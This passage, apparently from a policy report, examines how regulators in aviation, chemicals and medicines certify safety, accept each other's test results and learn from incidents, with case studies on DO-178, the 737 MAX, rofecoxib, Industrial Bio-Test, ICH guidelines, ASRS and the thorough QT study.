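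Critics object that none of this measures how often the software fails. Littlewood and Strigini described the approach as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". A report by the National Academies notes that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. The objectives are only loosely connected to failure rates. In the table, the allowed failure rate for Level A is a hundred times lower than for Level B, but Level A has only one more objective. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites an analysis of software for a military transport aircraft that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. DO-178C itself does not claim to measure reliability, and Lohn quotes its warning that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software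 error in the same way as that of a random hardware failure.

Rushby describes one way to connect careful development with failure rates. Evidence about development can increase confidence that a program has no dangerous mistakes at all, and then

probability of failure = probability that a dangerous mistake exists × probability of failure if one does

If careful work leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous mistake, and a program with such a mistake would fail once in 10,000 uses, the chance of a dangerous failure on any given use is 1 in 10 million. Testing can help estimate the failure rate, but nobody has good data on the chance that a mistake remains. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had collected little evidence of how well its methods work.

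Defenders of DO-178 can point to the service record. Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to a software failure. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 660 million hours in ten years. By the formula above, ten years without such a loss would rule out a rate higher than about 5 per billion hours for all the software on an aircraft together. That is much better than the 100 per billion hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) that British officials had allowed for all systems.

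This is strong evidence, but it became available only after the aircraft had carried passengers for years, and it does not show that DO-178 is the cause. Rushby also mentions the industry's thorough accident investigations, its experienced companies and the slow pace of change in aircraft design. Pilots have sometimes made up for failures too, as when a sensor unit on a Boeing 777 failed and upset the aircraft, and the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that companies trying to save money could drop a part of DO-178 that matters, because nobody knows which parts do. He proposed having teams check the same open-source program to each level in turn and count the mistakes they found.

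The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and ran off the end, killing two people. The software had delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust by about nine seconds because its conditions for treating the plane as on the ground had not been met. The software met its requirements, but they were unsafe in that situation. According to Daniels, most of the software-related incidents in one large collection were of this kind.

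In the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software also did what its requirements specified. It repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the movement. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. Its 2024 guidance lets manufacturers assume a correct response if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, but tells them to verify this with pilots and other specialists.

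*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which argues that authorities should set failure-rate limits for AI, repeats the claim that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, this is true only if software that follows a dangerous requirement does not count as having failed. DO-178 mainly checks that software meets its requirements, so it offers much less protection against bad requirements.

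### Three thousand patients

The same arithmetic applies to drug regulation, with patients in place of hours. If a drug causes a serious reaction in a proportion p of patients, the probability that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has the reaction, the trial excludes only risks above about 1 in 1,000. If 20 million people then take the drug, a reaction just below that rate could affect nearly 20,000 of them.

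Many drugs reach the market with less evidence. The 1,130 patients in suzetrigine's safety data were enough to exclude risks above about 1 in 380. For drugs used in long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, a 1994 ICH guideline recommends about 1,500 patients in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. According to the guideline, if none of those 100 has a particular serious reaction, the risk over a year is probably no higher than 3%.

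Unlike aviation regulators, drug regulators accept this openly. A patient may reasonably run a 1 in 1,000 risk for a drug that helps, and regulators expect to learn about rarer harms after approval. The rule of three is also limited to harms that appear during the trial and that patients would not otherwise suffer.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis. Older drugs of its type, such as naproxen, block two related enzymes, and blocking one of them can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib mainly blocked the other. The FDA approved it in May 1999 based on trials in which about 5,000 patients took it. The trials did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke.

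Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that the drug was easier on the stomach. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or rofecoxib for a median of nine months, with rofecoxib given at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. The results published in 2000 left out three of those 20 heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen protective. The FDA added the results to the drug's label in 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug.

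A trial called APPROVe settled the question, although Merck had designed it to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It assigned 2,586 patients to 25 milligrams of rofecoxib or a placebo for three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots affected 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

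In APPROVe, the harm affected about one extra patient in 64, a far higher risk than the 1 in 1,000 that testing 3,000 patients can rule out. The approval trials missed it because heart attacks are common anyway and most patients took the drug for too short a time. The yearly rate of these events in APPROVe was about 1.5% on rofecoxib and 0.8% on placebo. At those rates, a six-month trial with 1,000 people on each treatment would record about 7.5 events on rofecoxib and 4 on placebo. The difference of 3.5 is about equal to its standard deviation, √(7.5 + 4) ≈ 3.4, so random variation could easily hide it.

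Doctors' reports from ordinary practice were not much help either. Thalidomide caused birth defects so unusual that doctors could suspect a common cause from a few cases. But heart attacks are not unusual in older people with arthritis, so showing that there were extra ones required comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

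## How did countries come to accept each other's test results?

Merck sold rofecoxib in more than 80 countries, and their authorities judged it on largely the same trials. An authority that uses foreign evidence has to trust people it does not supervise, and how much depends on what it accepts. Chemicals regulators accept a foreign laboratory's data but interpret the data themselves. Drug regulators have agreed on what evidence to ask for, but each makes its own decision. Aviation authorities have to trust others most, because they often accept another authority's finding that a design is safe.

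### Industrial Bio-Test

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35 to 40% of all tests done by private US laboratories, according to *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023). Its largest customer was Monsanto, which wanted evidence that PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, did not cause cancer.

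Former staff said that loose rats chewed the feet of the caged ones, that dead animals decomposed before anyone could examine them, and that workers replaced dead animals without recording it. One assistant testified that the head of the toxicology section invented body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats. When IBT drafted a report calling one PCB mixture "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. Rosner and Markowitz have both testified as experts in lawsuits against Monsanto, but they quote the company's own documents, and in October 1983 a federal court found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and making false statements, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1983). The EPA had approved some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

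IBT was the worst case but not the only one. Schmidtsdorff and Strüh (2026), in *35 Years of GLP in Germany*, report that inspectors also found serious problems at the drug company G.D. Searle, and poor planning, untrained staff and missing records more widely. The FDA first noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study in 1976. It proposed rules for Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) that year and issued the final version in December 1978. The EPA followed with its own rules in 1983 and gave the IBT allegations as its reason.

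### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

GLP covers how a laboratory plans, performs, records, archives and reports a safety study. One named person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. The laboratory must have a written plan and standard procedures, and must keep the raw data so that an inspector can later reconstruct the study. A quality assurance unit, whose members do not work on the study, monitors it and reports to management.

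The arguments over the American rules show what the FDA thought would prevent another IBT. Companies asked whether the quality unit could inspect only a random sample of studies. The FDA (1978) refused, because studies and staff differ so much that good work in one phase of one study is little evidence of good work elsewhere. It wanted the unit to see each critical operation at least once and, for studies lasting more than six months, to inspect every three months. Companies also feared that the FDA would read the unit's internal reports. The agency agreed not to ask for records of problems during its routine inspections, since staff would be less candid if they expected the government to read their reports.

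The FDA also accepted that the quality unit should not judge a study's scientific merits. The unit checks that the staff followed the plan and that the final report matches the data. A study can therefore comply with GLP even if its plan describes a poor test.

This limit came up in a dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objected that American and European agencies had relied mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies to call the chemical safe, and had given much less weight to hundreds of government-funded studies outside GLP. *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* replied that regulators can audit the raw data from GLP studies, and that many laboratories had already checked most of the required test methods against one another. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*,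 answered that the rules were meant to set standards of record-keeping and make fraud less likely. The critics are right on that narrow point, because an audit can show that the rats received the stated dose but not that the prescribed measurements would have detected the harm.

### Tested once, accepted everywhere

In the late 1970s the United States and the European Community passed laws that required data on new chemicals. An exporter could expect to pay for much the same animal studies in every large market, with small differences in method. The OECD, whose members made most of the world's chemicals, set up an expert group in 1978 to turn the FDA's proposed rules into international principles.

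The result was the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and GLP, every other member must accept its data for assessment. The guidelines, which included the LD50 test until 2002, specify the test method, and GLP gives some assurance that the laboratory used it. The obligation is legally binding but narrow, because each country still decides which tests to require and what the results mean. Two countries may therefore accept the same study and regulate the chemical differently.

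The 1981 decision did not specify how a country could check that a foreign laboratory followed GLP. A 1989 act required members to set up national authorities that inspect laboratories and audit individual studies by comparing the raw data with the report. According to the Government of Canada, the act also freed members from having to accept data from countries that had not done this. The OECD now sends evaluators to check each national programme every ten years.

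In Germany, for example, there have been 1,968 inspections since 1990, according to Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, who work for the German monitoring bureau. At the end of 2024 the programme covered 143 German sites, and inspectors visit a typical site about every three years. The law allowed four years between inspections until 2011, when Germany shortened the interval on the OECD's recommendation.

### How much it saves

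The best-known figure for the benefit, about €309 million a year, comes from the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. The OECD surveyed governments and companies in 2018 and asked, in effect, how much testing companies would have to repeat if the system did not exist. New pesticides make up about two-thirds of the savings. Companies bring out around 11 a year, spend about €21.5 million testing each, and sell each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The surveys suggested that without common methods a second region would refuse 35% of the data. The yearly saving is then

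2.5 further regions × 35% × 11 pesticides × €21.5 million ≈ €207 million

The OECD added savings on other chemicals and on paperwork, which brought the total to €318 million, and subtracted €8 million for staff, meetings and travel.

The result depends heavily on the 35%, an estimate of what would happen without the system that comes largely from companies that benefit from it. If the true share were 20%, the saving on pesticides would be €118 million. The OECD considers its assumption cautious, because a country would be unlikely to accept as much as 65% of the data from unfamiliar methods. However, it did not subtract the cost of national inspectors or of the laboratories' quality units. It also left out medicines, because the drug companies' answers were inconsistent. The saving is probably large, but the method is not precise enough to support a figure as exact as €309 million.

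The OECD estimated that its programme also spares about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone, partly by promoting computer models that predict toxicity.

### Drug regulators and companies write the rules together

Drug regulators had a similar problem, and it was more expensive because the studies included trials in patients. In April 1990, regulators from the European Community, Japan and the United States met in Brussels with associations of research-based drug companies from the same three regions and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies wanted to stop repeating studies for each region. Regulators wanted to shorten the wait for new medicines without lowering their standards, and they needed data that only companies held.

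According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, a guideline goes through five steps. First, an expert working group from regulators and industry agrees on a draft. Second, the members confirm that there is enough scientific consensus, and the regulators adopt the draft for consultation. Third, each authority collects comments in its own region. Fourth, the regulators alone adopt the final text, so companies can shape a guideline but cannot approve it. Fifth, each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

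ICH has issued about 70 guidelines, according to the FDA. It also designed a common format for applications, the common technical document, which the regions agreed on in 2000. One of its five parts holds the forms that each region requires. The other four are the same everywhere and hold the summaries, manufacturing data, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. A company that has prepared an application for Japan no longer has to rebuild it for Europe.

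None of this obliges one authority to follow another's decision. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing it.

### Did the two-year rat study tell regulators anything new?

ICH's revision of its cancer guideline shows what regulators and companies can learn by pooling data. If patients will take a drug for six months or more, regulators usually want to know whether it could cause cancer. Under a 1997 ICH guideline, companies gave the drug to rats for two years and also tested it in mice. Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, who represented industry in the revision, report in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (2024) that a standard rat study uses 500 to 700 animals.

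Scientists from several drug companies suspected that they could often predict the result of a two-year tumour study from earlier evidence, so they compared the two for 182 drugs. For drugs that caused no worrying tissue changes in shorter rat studies, did not disturb hormones and did not damage genes, 82% of the two-year studies found no tumours. The tumours in the rest were of doubtful relevance to people.

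But the scientists already knew the answers when they looked for the pattern. ICH therefore asked companies to make their predictions in advance (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024, *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*). A company with a rat study planned or under way had to write down whether it expected tumours and whether the study would add anything. The deadline was 18 months into the study, later shortened to 14, and the company could not look at interim results first. The organisers rejected one submission that included interim results. Regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States, later joined by Canada and Switzerland, each reviewed the predictions without knowing the company or the drug. When the rat studies ended, the regulators judged the tumour results before looking at the predictions again.

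By the end they had 45 complete cases:

| Regulators' prediction | Drugs | Tumours in rats | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain, so the rat study is worth doing | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Likely in rats, but not in people | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely in rats or people | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Where the regulators were uncertain, some studies found tumours and others did not, so those studies were informative. Where they expected no tumours, they were nearly always right. They were much worse at predicting tumours, since only four of the twelve drugs in the third row clearly caused them.

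The one surprise in the last row was a heart drug that caused uterine cancer in rats at about twice the exposure expected in patients. Neither the company nor the regulators had predicted it, although the rats' uteruses had become heavier in the six-month study. The regulators concluded that such a change might be a sign of a hormonal effect. Twelve cases are also too few to be reassuring, because one error in twelve is compatible with a true error rate as high as 38%, although the earlier comparisons of old data make a rate that high unlikely.

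Companies thought that 31 of the 45 rat studies would add nothing. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of those cases, but all the regulators agreed in only 12, so they put the share of avoidable studies at 27% of the 45. The share among all new drugs may be lower, because companies chose which drugs to submit and ICH had encouraged them to send those for which they thought the study unnecessary.

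After ten years of work, ICH adopted the revised guideline, S1B(R1), on 4 August 2022. A company may now argue from the other evidence that a rat study is unnecessary. According to ALTEX, a journal on alternatives to animal testing, Switzerland applied the change the same day, the United States that November and the European Union in March 2023. Companies that took part gained nothing directly, because they still had to finish their rat studies. They contributed because a successful result would save them money later, and because regulators signed confidentiality agreements and kept industry members out of meetings that discussed rivals' drugs.

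This is a good example of the loop between tests and standards, and no deaths were needed to start it. But it required an existing common guideline. Because companies everywhere had run the same rat study for decades, their results were similar enough to compare.

### Trials in people

ICH also writes the rules for running clinical trials, called Good Clinical Practice. The first version, in 1996, covered patients' consent, the trial's written plan, record-keeping and monitoring. A regulator can more easily use a foreign trial that followed rules the regulator recognises. Since 2008 the FDA has accepted foreign trials that it did not authorise in advance, as long as they followed Good Clinical Practice and the agency can inspect them if necessary.

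Many sponsors applied the guideline as a checklist and paid monitors to visit hospitals and compare every entry with the patient's records. In 2016 more than a hundred researchers complained publicly that this raised the cost of trials, including simple trials of familiar drugs, without making them more reliable. Under the latest revision, E6(R3), which ICH adopted in January 2025, sponsors should identify the few things that matter most to patients' safety and the reliability of the results, and match their checks to the risk. The revision also covers data that patients record at home. The European Union began to apply it in July 2025, and the FDA published it that September.

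### Aircraft that cross borders

International flights would be impractical if every country re-examined each arriving aircraft. In December 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Article 33, a state must recognise another state's certificate for an aircraft if the rules behind it meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state that cannot meet a standard, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO, which informs the other states.

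For decades ICAO had no systematic way to check whether states applied its standards as they claimed. The United States began assessing foreign aviation authorities in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. ICAO started voluntary audits in the mid-1990s and made them compulsory in 1999. Its auditors examine the national authority, for example whether it has enough qualified inspectors, and ICAO publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but other states can refuse entry to airlines from a country with poor oversight.

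Article 33 covers foreign aircraft on visits. If an airline buys an aircraft from abroad and registers it at home, its own country's authority has to approve the design. Repeating thousands of hours of flight and ground tests would be expensive and might reveal little, so countries that make aircraft sign bilateral agreements, such as the one between the United States and the European Union that took effect in 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's country does the full certification. The other authority "validates" it by examining selected matters, such as novel features or differences between the two sets of rules, and relies on the first authority for the rest.

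### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. EASA, the European Union's agency, validated it the same month, and other countries followed. The aircraft had a new flight control function, MCAS, which contributed to the crashes of 2018 and 2019. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA staff who had assessed the earlier version did not know about the change. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

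Foreign authorities adopted the FAA's conclusions, including their gaps. Emails that Boeing gave to Congress show how one acceptance could be used to obtain the next. In 2017 the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered training its pilots for the MAX in a simulator. Boeing's chief technical pilot told the airline that this was unnecessary and that the American, European, Canadian and Chinese authorities, among others, had accepted a computer course as enough. Lion Air dropped the idea. On 29 October 2018 one of its MAX aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

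The aircraft kept flying, although FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a correction, the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of the estimate only a year later. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. Both had relied on the FAA's findings, but the FAA was among the last to act, on 13 March.

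A second authority gives passengers another chance that someone will notice a fault, but only if it does its own checks. Suppose that each of two authorities would miss one dangerous design fault in ten. If they work independently, both will miss only about one in a hundred. If the second adopts the first one's findings, they will still miss one in ten, however many other countries do the same. Bilateral agreements reduce this problem by letting the second authority examine novel features itself, but that works only if someone recognises a feature as novel and describes it that way.

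Afterwards the other authorities relied on the FAA less. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. EASA insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself and reviewed flight control systems that it had previously left to the FAA. It sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft in September 2020 and persuaded Boeing to develop an additional check on the sensor readings. The FAA let the MAX return to service that November and EASA did so in January 2021, but China did not until December 2021. Canada let pilots disable a distracting false stall warning, which the FAA did not at first allow.

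In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without the pilots' input. Neither Congress nor Europe stopped authorities from delegating work to manufacturers or relying on each other. Each authority had learned to choose more carefully what to examine itself, which made approvals slower.

### Who benefits from common rules

Critics of harmonisation object that large companies and rich countries write the rules to suit themselves. ICH's founding members were three wealthy regions and their research-based drug companies. Patients, makers of generic drugs and poorer countries had no vote. The sociologist John Abraham has argued that ICH tended to settle on the less demanding requirement when regions differed. The FDA, for example, had generally asked for year-long toxicity studies in rats, but a 1998 guideline settled on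 six months, as in Europe and Japan. ICH defended the shorter study on the grounds that pooled data showed little new after six months. The rat cancer study gives some support to that kind of argument, but in that case regulators tested the proposal in advance, and they agreed unanimously with the companies in fewer than half of the cases where companies thought the study unnecessary.

Strict common rules can also harm poorer countries. A WHO meeting in 2001 discussed the danger that if countries outside ICH adopted its quality standards, local makers of essential medicines would be put out of business without a clear gain for patients. GLP also burdens small laboratories, which need a quality unit and archives much as large ones do.

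Defenders reply that without common rules, only large companies could afford to meet every country's separate requirements. Testing a pesticide costs about the same whether the company is large or small, so repeating tests hurts small companies more. A country with few toxicologists can also use results it could not afford to produce. Membership has also widened. The OECD opened its system to non-members in 1997, and several have since joined in full, including India, Brazil and South Africa. ICH became a global association in 2015, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, and China's regulator joined two years later.

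The reply is convincing about cost but less so about access. By Schmidtsdorff and Strüh's count, the 45 countries in the OECD's system in 2025 had only 40% of the world's population. Members don't have to accept data from any other country, even from a good study, until that country has a monitoring programme that passes the OECD's evaluation. Three laboratories in China have a partial way round this because German inspectors monitor them, but their studies still fall outside the agreement and other countries can refuse them.

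## How are lessons from incidents shared, and do they change the tests?

The two 737 MAX crashes happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, far from the engineers who had designed the aircraft and the officials who had certified it. When countries accept each other's tests, a faulty product can reach many of them, and the first sign of the fault may come from an airline or hospital that has never dealt with its testers. Aviation and medicine have each built channels to send such evidence back.

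### Investigating crashes without assigning blame

Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner crashes must open an inquiry, following the rules in Annex 13. According to ICAO's *Accident Investigation*, the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative to take part, and a country whose citizens died may send an expert. The investigators must normally send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days. They should publish a final report within a year, or else make a public statement on each anniversary of the accident.

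ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes preventing accidents the only objective of an investigation and excludes blame and liability. This is because a pilot or engineer who expects the inquiry to end in a prosecution is likely to say as little as possible. The annex also tells countries to protect cockpit recordings and witness statements from most uses outside the investigation. Courts can still decide separately who was at fault.

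Air accident investigators can recommend rule changes but cannot make them. A foreign authority that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing. After the Roselawn crash, the FAA took twenty years to change its icing test.

A warning can spread much faster. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell 737 MAX pilots that false sensor readings could push the nose down, and which existing procedure to use. The order did not change the software, and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

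### A near miss at Dulles

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud. It descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the approach chart did not show the altitude limits adequately, and the crew misunderstood air traffic control's wording.

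Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. The crew reported it through United's new anonymous reporting scheme. The airline warned its own pilots and notified the FAA, but nobody had a reliable way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

The FAA announced a national reporting programme about five months after the crash, according to Werfelman. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA can suspend their licences. So the FAA paid for the programme and asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

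A pilot, controller or mechanic who sends NASA a report writes their name on a strip attached to it. NASA's analysts can phone the person for details before NASA detaches the strip and returns it as proof of the date. The analysts then remove anything else that identifies the person and add the report to a database.

The FAA also offers limited immunity. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will not fine anyone who reported the event within ten days or suspend their licence. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must have had no other in the past five years. Accidents, crimes and a lack of competence are excluded. Pilots therefore benefit from reporting even if nobody acts on their reports.

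By 1996 NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing who sent any of them, and had issued more than 2,500 alerts, about one for every 135 reports. One alert concerned confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport. The reports mostly described what pilots see. In March 1996 airline pilots sent 1,815 of the 2,568 reports, while controllers sent 83, and cabin crew, mechanics, military staff and others together sent 33.

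Denmark's experience is a rough test of whether legal protection encourages reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity if they reported incidents promptly, and made it an offence not to report. According to the air traffic service, the number of reports rose from 15 in the year before the law to about 980 in the first year after it. Most of that rise presumably came from more reporting rather than more incidents, so the number of reports should not be read as a rate of incidents.

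Lessons from such reports usually change procedures, charts and training, which regulators can alter quickly. After the Dulles crash, for example, the FAA required pilots to hold their last assigned altitude until they reach a published part of the approach. Certification requirements change more slowly. In 1996 an FAA team used accident and incident records to show that crews were often confused about what their cockpit automation was doing, but the FAA did not adopt a design rule on the subject for new airliners until 2013.

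### How a signal emerges from reports about medicines

WHO began its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, after thalidomide, as a ten-country pilot. In each member country, a national centre collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, pharmacists, companies and often patients, and sends copies to VigiBase, a shared database run from Uppsala in Sweden. VigiBase held more than 40 million reports from over 180 members in February 2025, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The global medicines safety database*. A reaction that appears once in each of ten countries may look like coincidence locally, but the pooled reports can reveal a pattern. The database's published profile, *VigiBase*, reports that setting it up also helped countries record reports in the same way.

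A count of reports means little by itself, because many doctors never report and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. Analysts therefore compare the count with what the rest of the database would predict. Suppose the database holds a million reports, of which 1,010 describe liver failure. Two hundred reports concern one particular drug, and ten of those describe liver failure. If the drug had no special connection with liver failure, the analysts would expect

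200 × 1,010 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.2 reports

Uppsala's method turns the comparison into a score:

log₂ [(observed + ½) ÷ (expected + ½)] = log₂ (10.5 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 3.9

A score of zero means no excess, and each further point means a doubling. Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts keeps a single report from producing a very high score. If analysts expect 0.01 reports and receive one, that is 100 times the expected number, but the score is only about 1.6, and its uncertainty range extends well below zero.

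A high score is only a reason to investigate further. Specialists read the individual reports to see whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it ended when the patient stopped taking it, and whether another drug or illness could explain it. They look for a biological mechanism and then, if possible, use health records to compare users of the drug with similar non-users. The scoring method works best for unusual reactions, so it was little help with rofecoxib. Publicity can also distort the scores by prompting doctors to report reactions they previously ignored.

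### Terfenadine

Terfenadine, an antihistamine for hay fever that did not make people sleepy, went on sale in the United States as Seldane in 1985. In 1989, doctors at the naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, treated a 39-year-old woman who had been fainting for two days. She had torsades de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. According to FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use*, she was taking terfenadine and an antibiotic, and had treated herself with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug.

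Her heart trace also showed a very long QT interval. This is the time from the start of the electrical signal that makes the heart's main pumping chambers contract until they have reset. Corrected for heart rate, hers was 655 milliseconds, compared with a usual value of about 400.

The body quickly converts nearly all terfenadine into another substance, fexofenadine, which relieves the hay fever. Ketoconazole blocks that conversion, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and blocks a channel that lets potassium out of heart cells. As a result, the cells reset too slowly. Patients with liver disease run the same risk without taking a second drug.

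*Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment* (Pater, 2005) reports that cardiologists examined heart traces during terfenadine's development and found nothing. Volunteers who took the normal dose alone had hardly any terfenadine in their blood. A later study found that this dose lengthened the QT interval by about 6 milliseconds on average, much less than the interval varies in one person over a day.

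Officials first relied on warnings. The manufacturer wrote to doctors in August 1990. The FDA then asked for a stronger warning (FDA, 1992), and the company sent 600,000 messages to doctors, pharmacists and other health workers. Such warnings protect patients only if everyone who prescribes or sells either drug remembers them. In January 1997 the FDA proposed withdrawing terfenadine, reasoning that patients could now take fexofenadine itself and get essentially all the benefit without the danger (Federal Register, 1997).

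Estimates of the harm differ widely. Supermarket News reported that an FDA official knew of 40 documented cases and eight deaths. A Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review, *Seldane Should Be Taken Off Market, Fda Says*, cited an agency figure of perhaps hundreds of deaths. The smaller figure covers only documented cases, and the larger one seems to include suspected deaths.

### A test for the heart

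Terfenadine was one of at least four drugs that companies withdrew between 1997 and 2001 because of this rhythm disturbance, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*. The disturbance is far too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand patients. But these drugs lengthen the QT interval in nearly everyone who takes enough of them, so a study of a few dozen volunteers can detect that effect.

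In May 2005, ICH adopted guideline E14, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential*, which asks companies to test most new drugs in a "thorough QT study", usually in healthy volunteers. The volunteers take the drug at well above the normal dose, if that is safe, or together with another drug that blocks its breakdown. The second option reproduces what happened to the woman in Bethesda.

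Drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the rhythm disturbance. No study can measure an average exactly, so E14 sets the limit on the uncertainty. A drug passes if the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is below 10 milliseconds at every time after the dose. If the largest average effect is 6 milliseconds with a standard error of 3, the upper end is

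6 + 1.645 × 3 = 10.9

and the drug fails. With 2.25 times as many volunteers the standard error falls to 2, the upper end falls to 9.3, and the same drug passes. A company therefore gains nothing from a small, vague study.

A drug company could still gain from a careless study, since badly measured heart traces might hide a real effect. Some volunteers therefore take a drug known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the study fails to detect moxifloxacin's effect, a reassuring result for the new drug does not count. The insulin laboratories had used their standard powder in much the same way.

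Under E14, a company whose drug fails the study must take more heart traces in later trials, but failing does not mean that the drug is dangerous. Many companies did not want to continue with such a drug. Lester (2021), in *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*, argues that they may have abandoned useful drugs that had never caused a serious rhythm disturbance. A companion guideline, S7B, had companies test early on whether a drug blocks the potassium channel, and the result could end a project before any human took the drug. But verapamil, an established heart drug, blocks that channel strongly without causing the disturbance, because it also blocks other channels, which offsets the effect.

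Nobody can count the good drugs that companies dropped. Lester works for a firm that runs trials for drug companies, but regulators share part of the concern. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025), written by FDA staff, mentions worries that companies abandon promising drugs or overlook other kinds of toxicity because they concentrate on this one.

In response, regulators, companies and academics began a project in 2013 to measure a drug's effect on several heart channels and combine the results in a computer model of a heart cell. Other researchers looked for a cheaper human study. The original analysis compares drug and placebo separately at each time after the dose, and random error at any one time can make a harmless drug fail. The alternative fits one line to all the measurements, relating the change in the interval to the drug's concentration in the blood, and estimates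 the effect at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. In a 2014 pilot with six drugs whose effects were already known, this method's results matched those effects in a small group of people.

ICH (2015) accepted the new analysis as a basis for decisions and let companies use data from their first human trials, which already raise the dose step by step. A further revision, which took effect in Europe in August 2022, lets good laboratory and animal results make up for some gaps in the human data, according to EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022). Slides from Japan's drug regulator, *ICH E14 S7B Implementation Working Group*, describe another revision planned for 2026, which would use fewer animals by adding the heart measurements to toxicity studies that companies run anyway.

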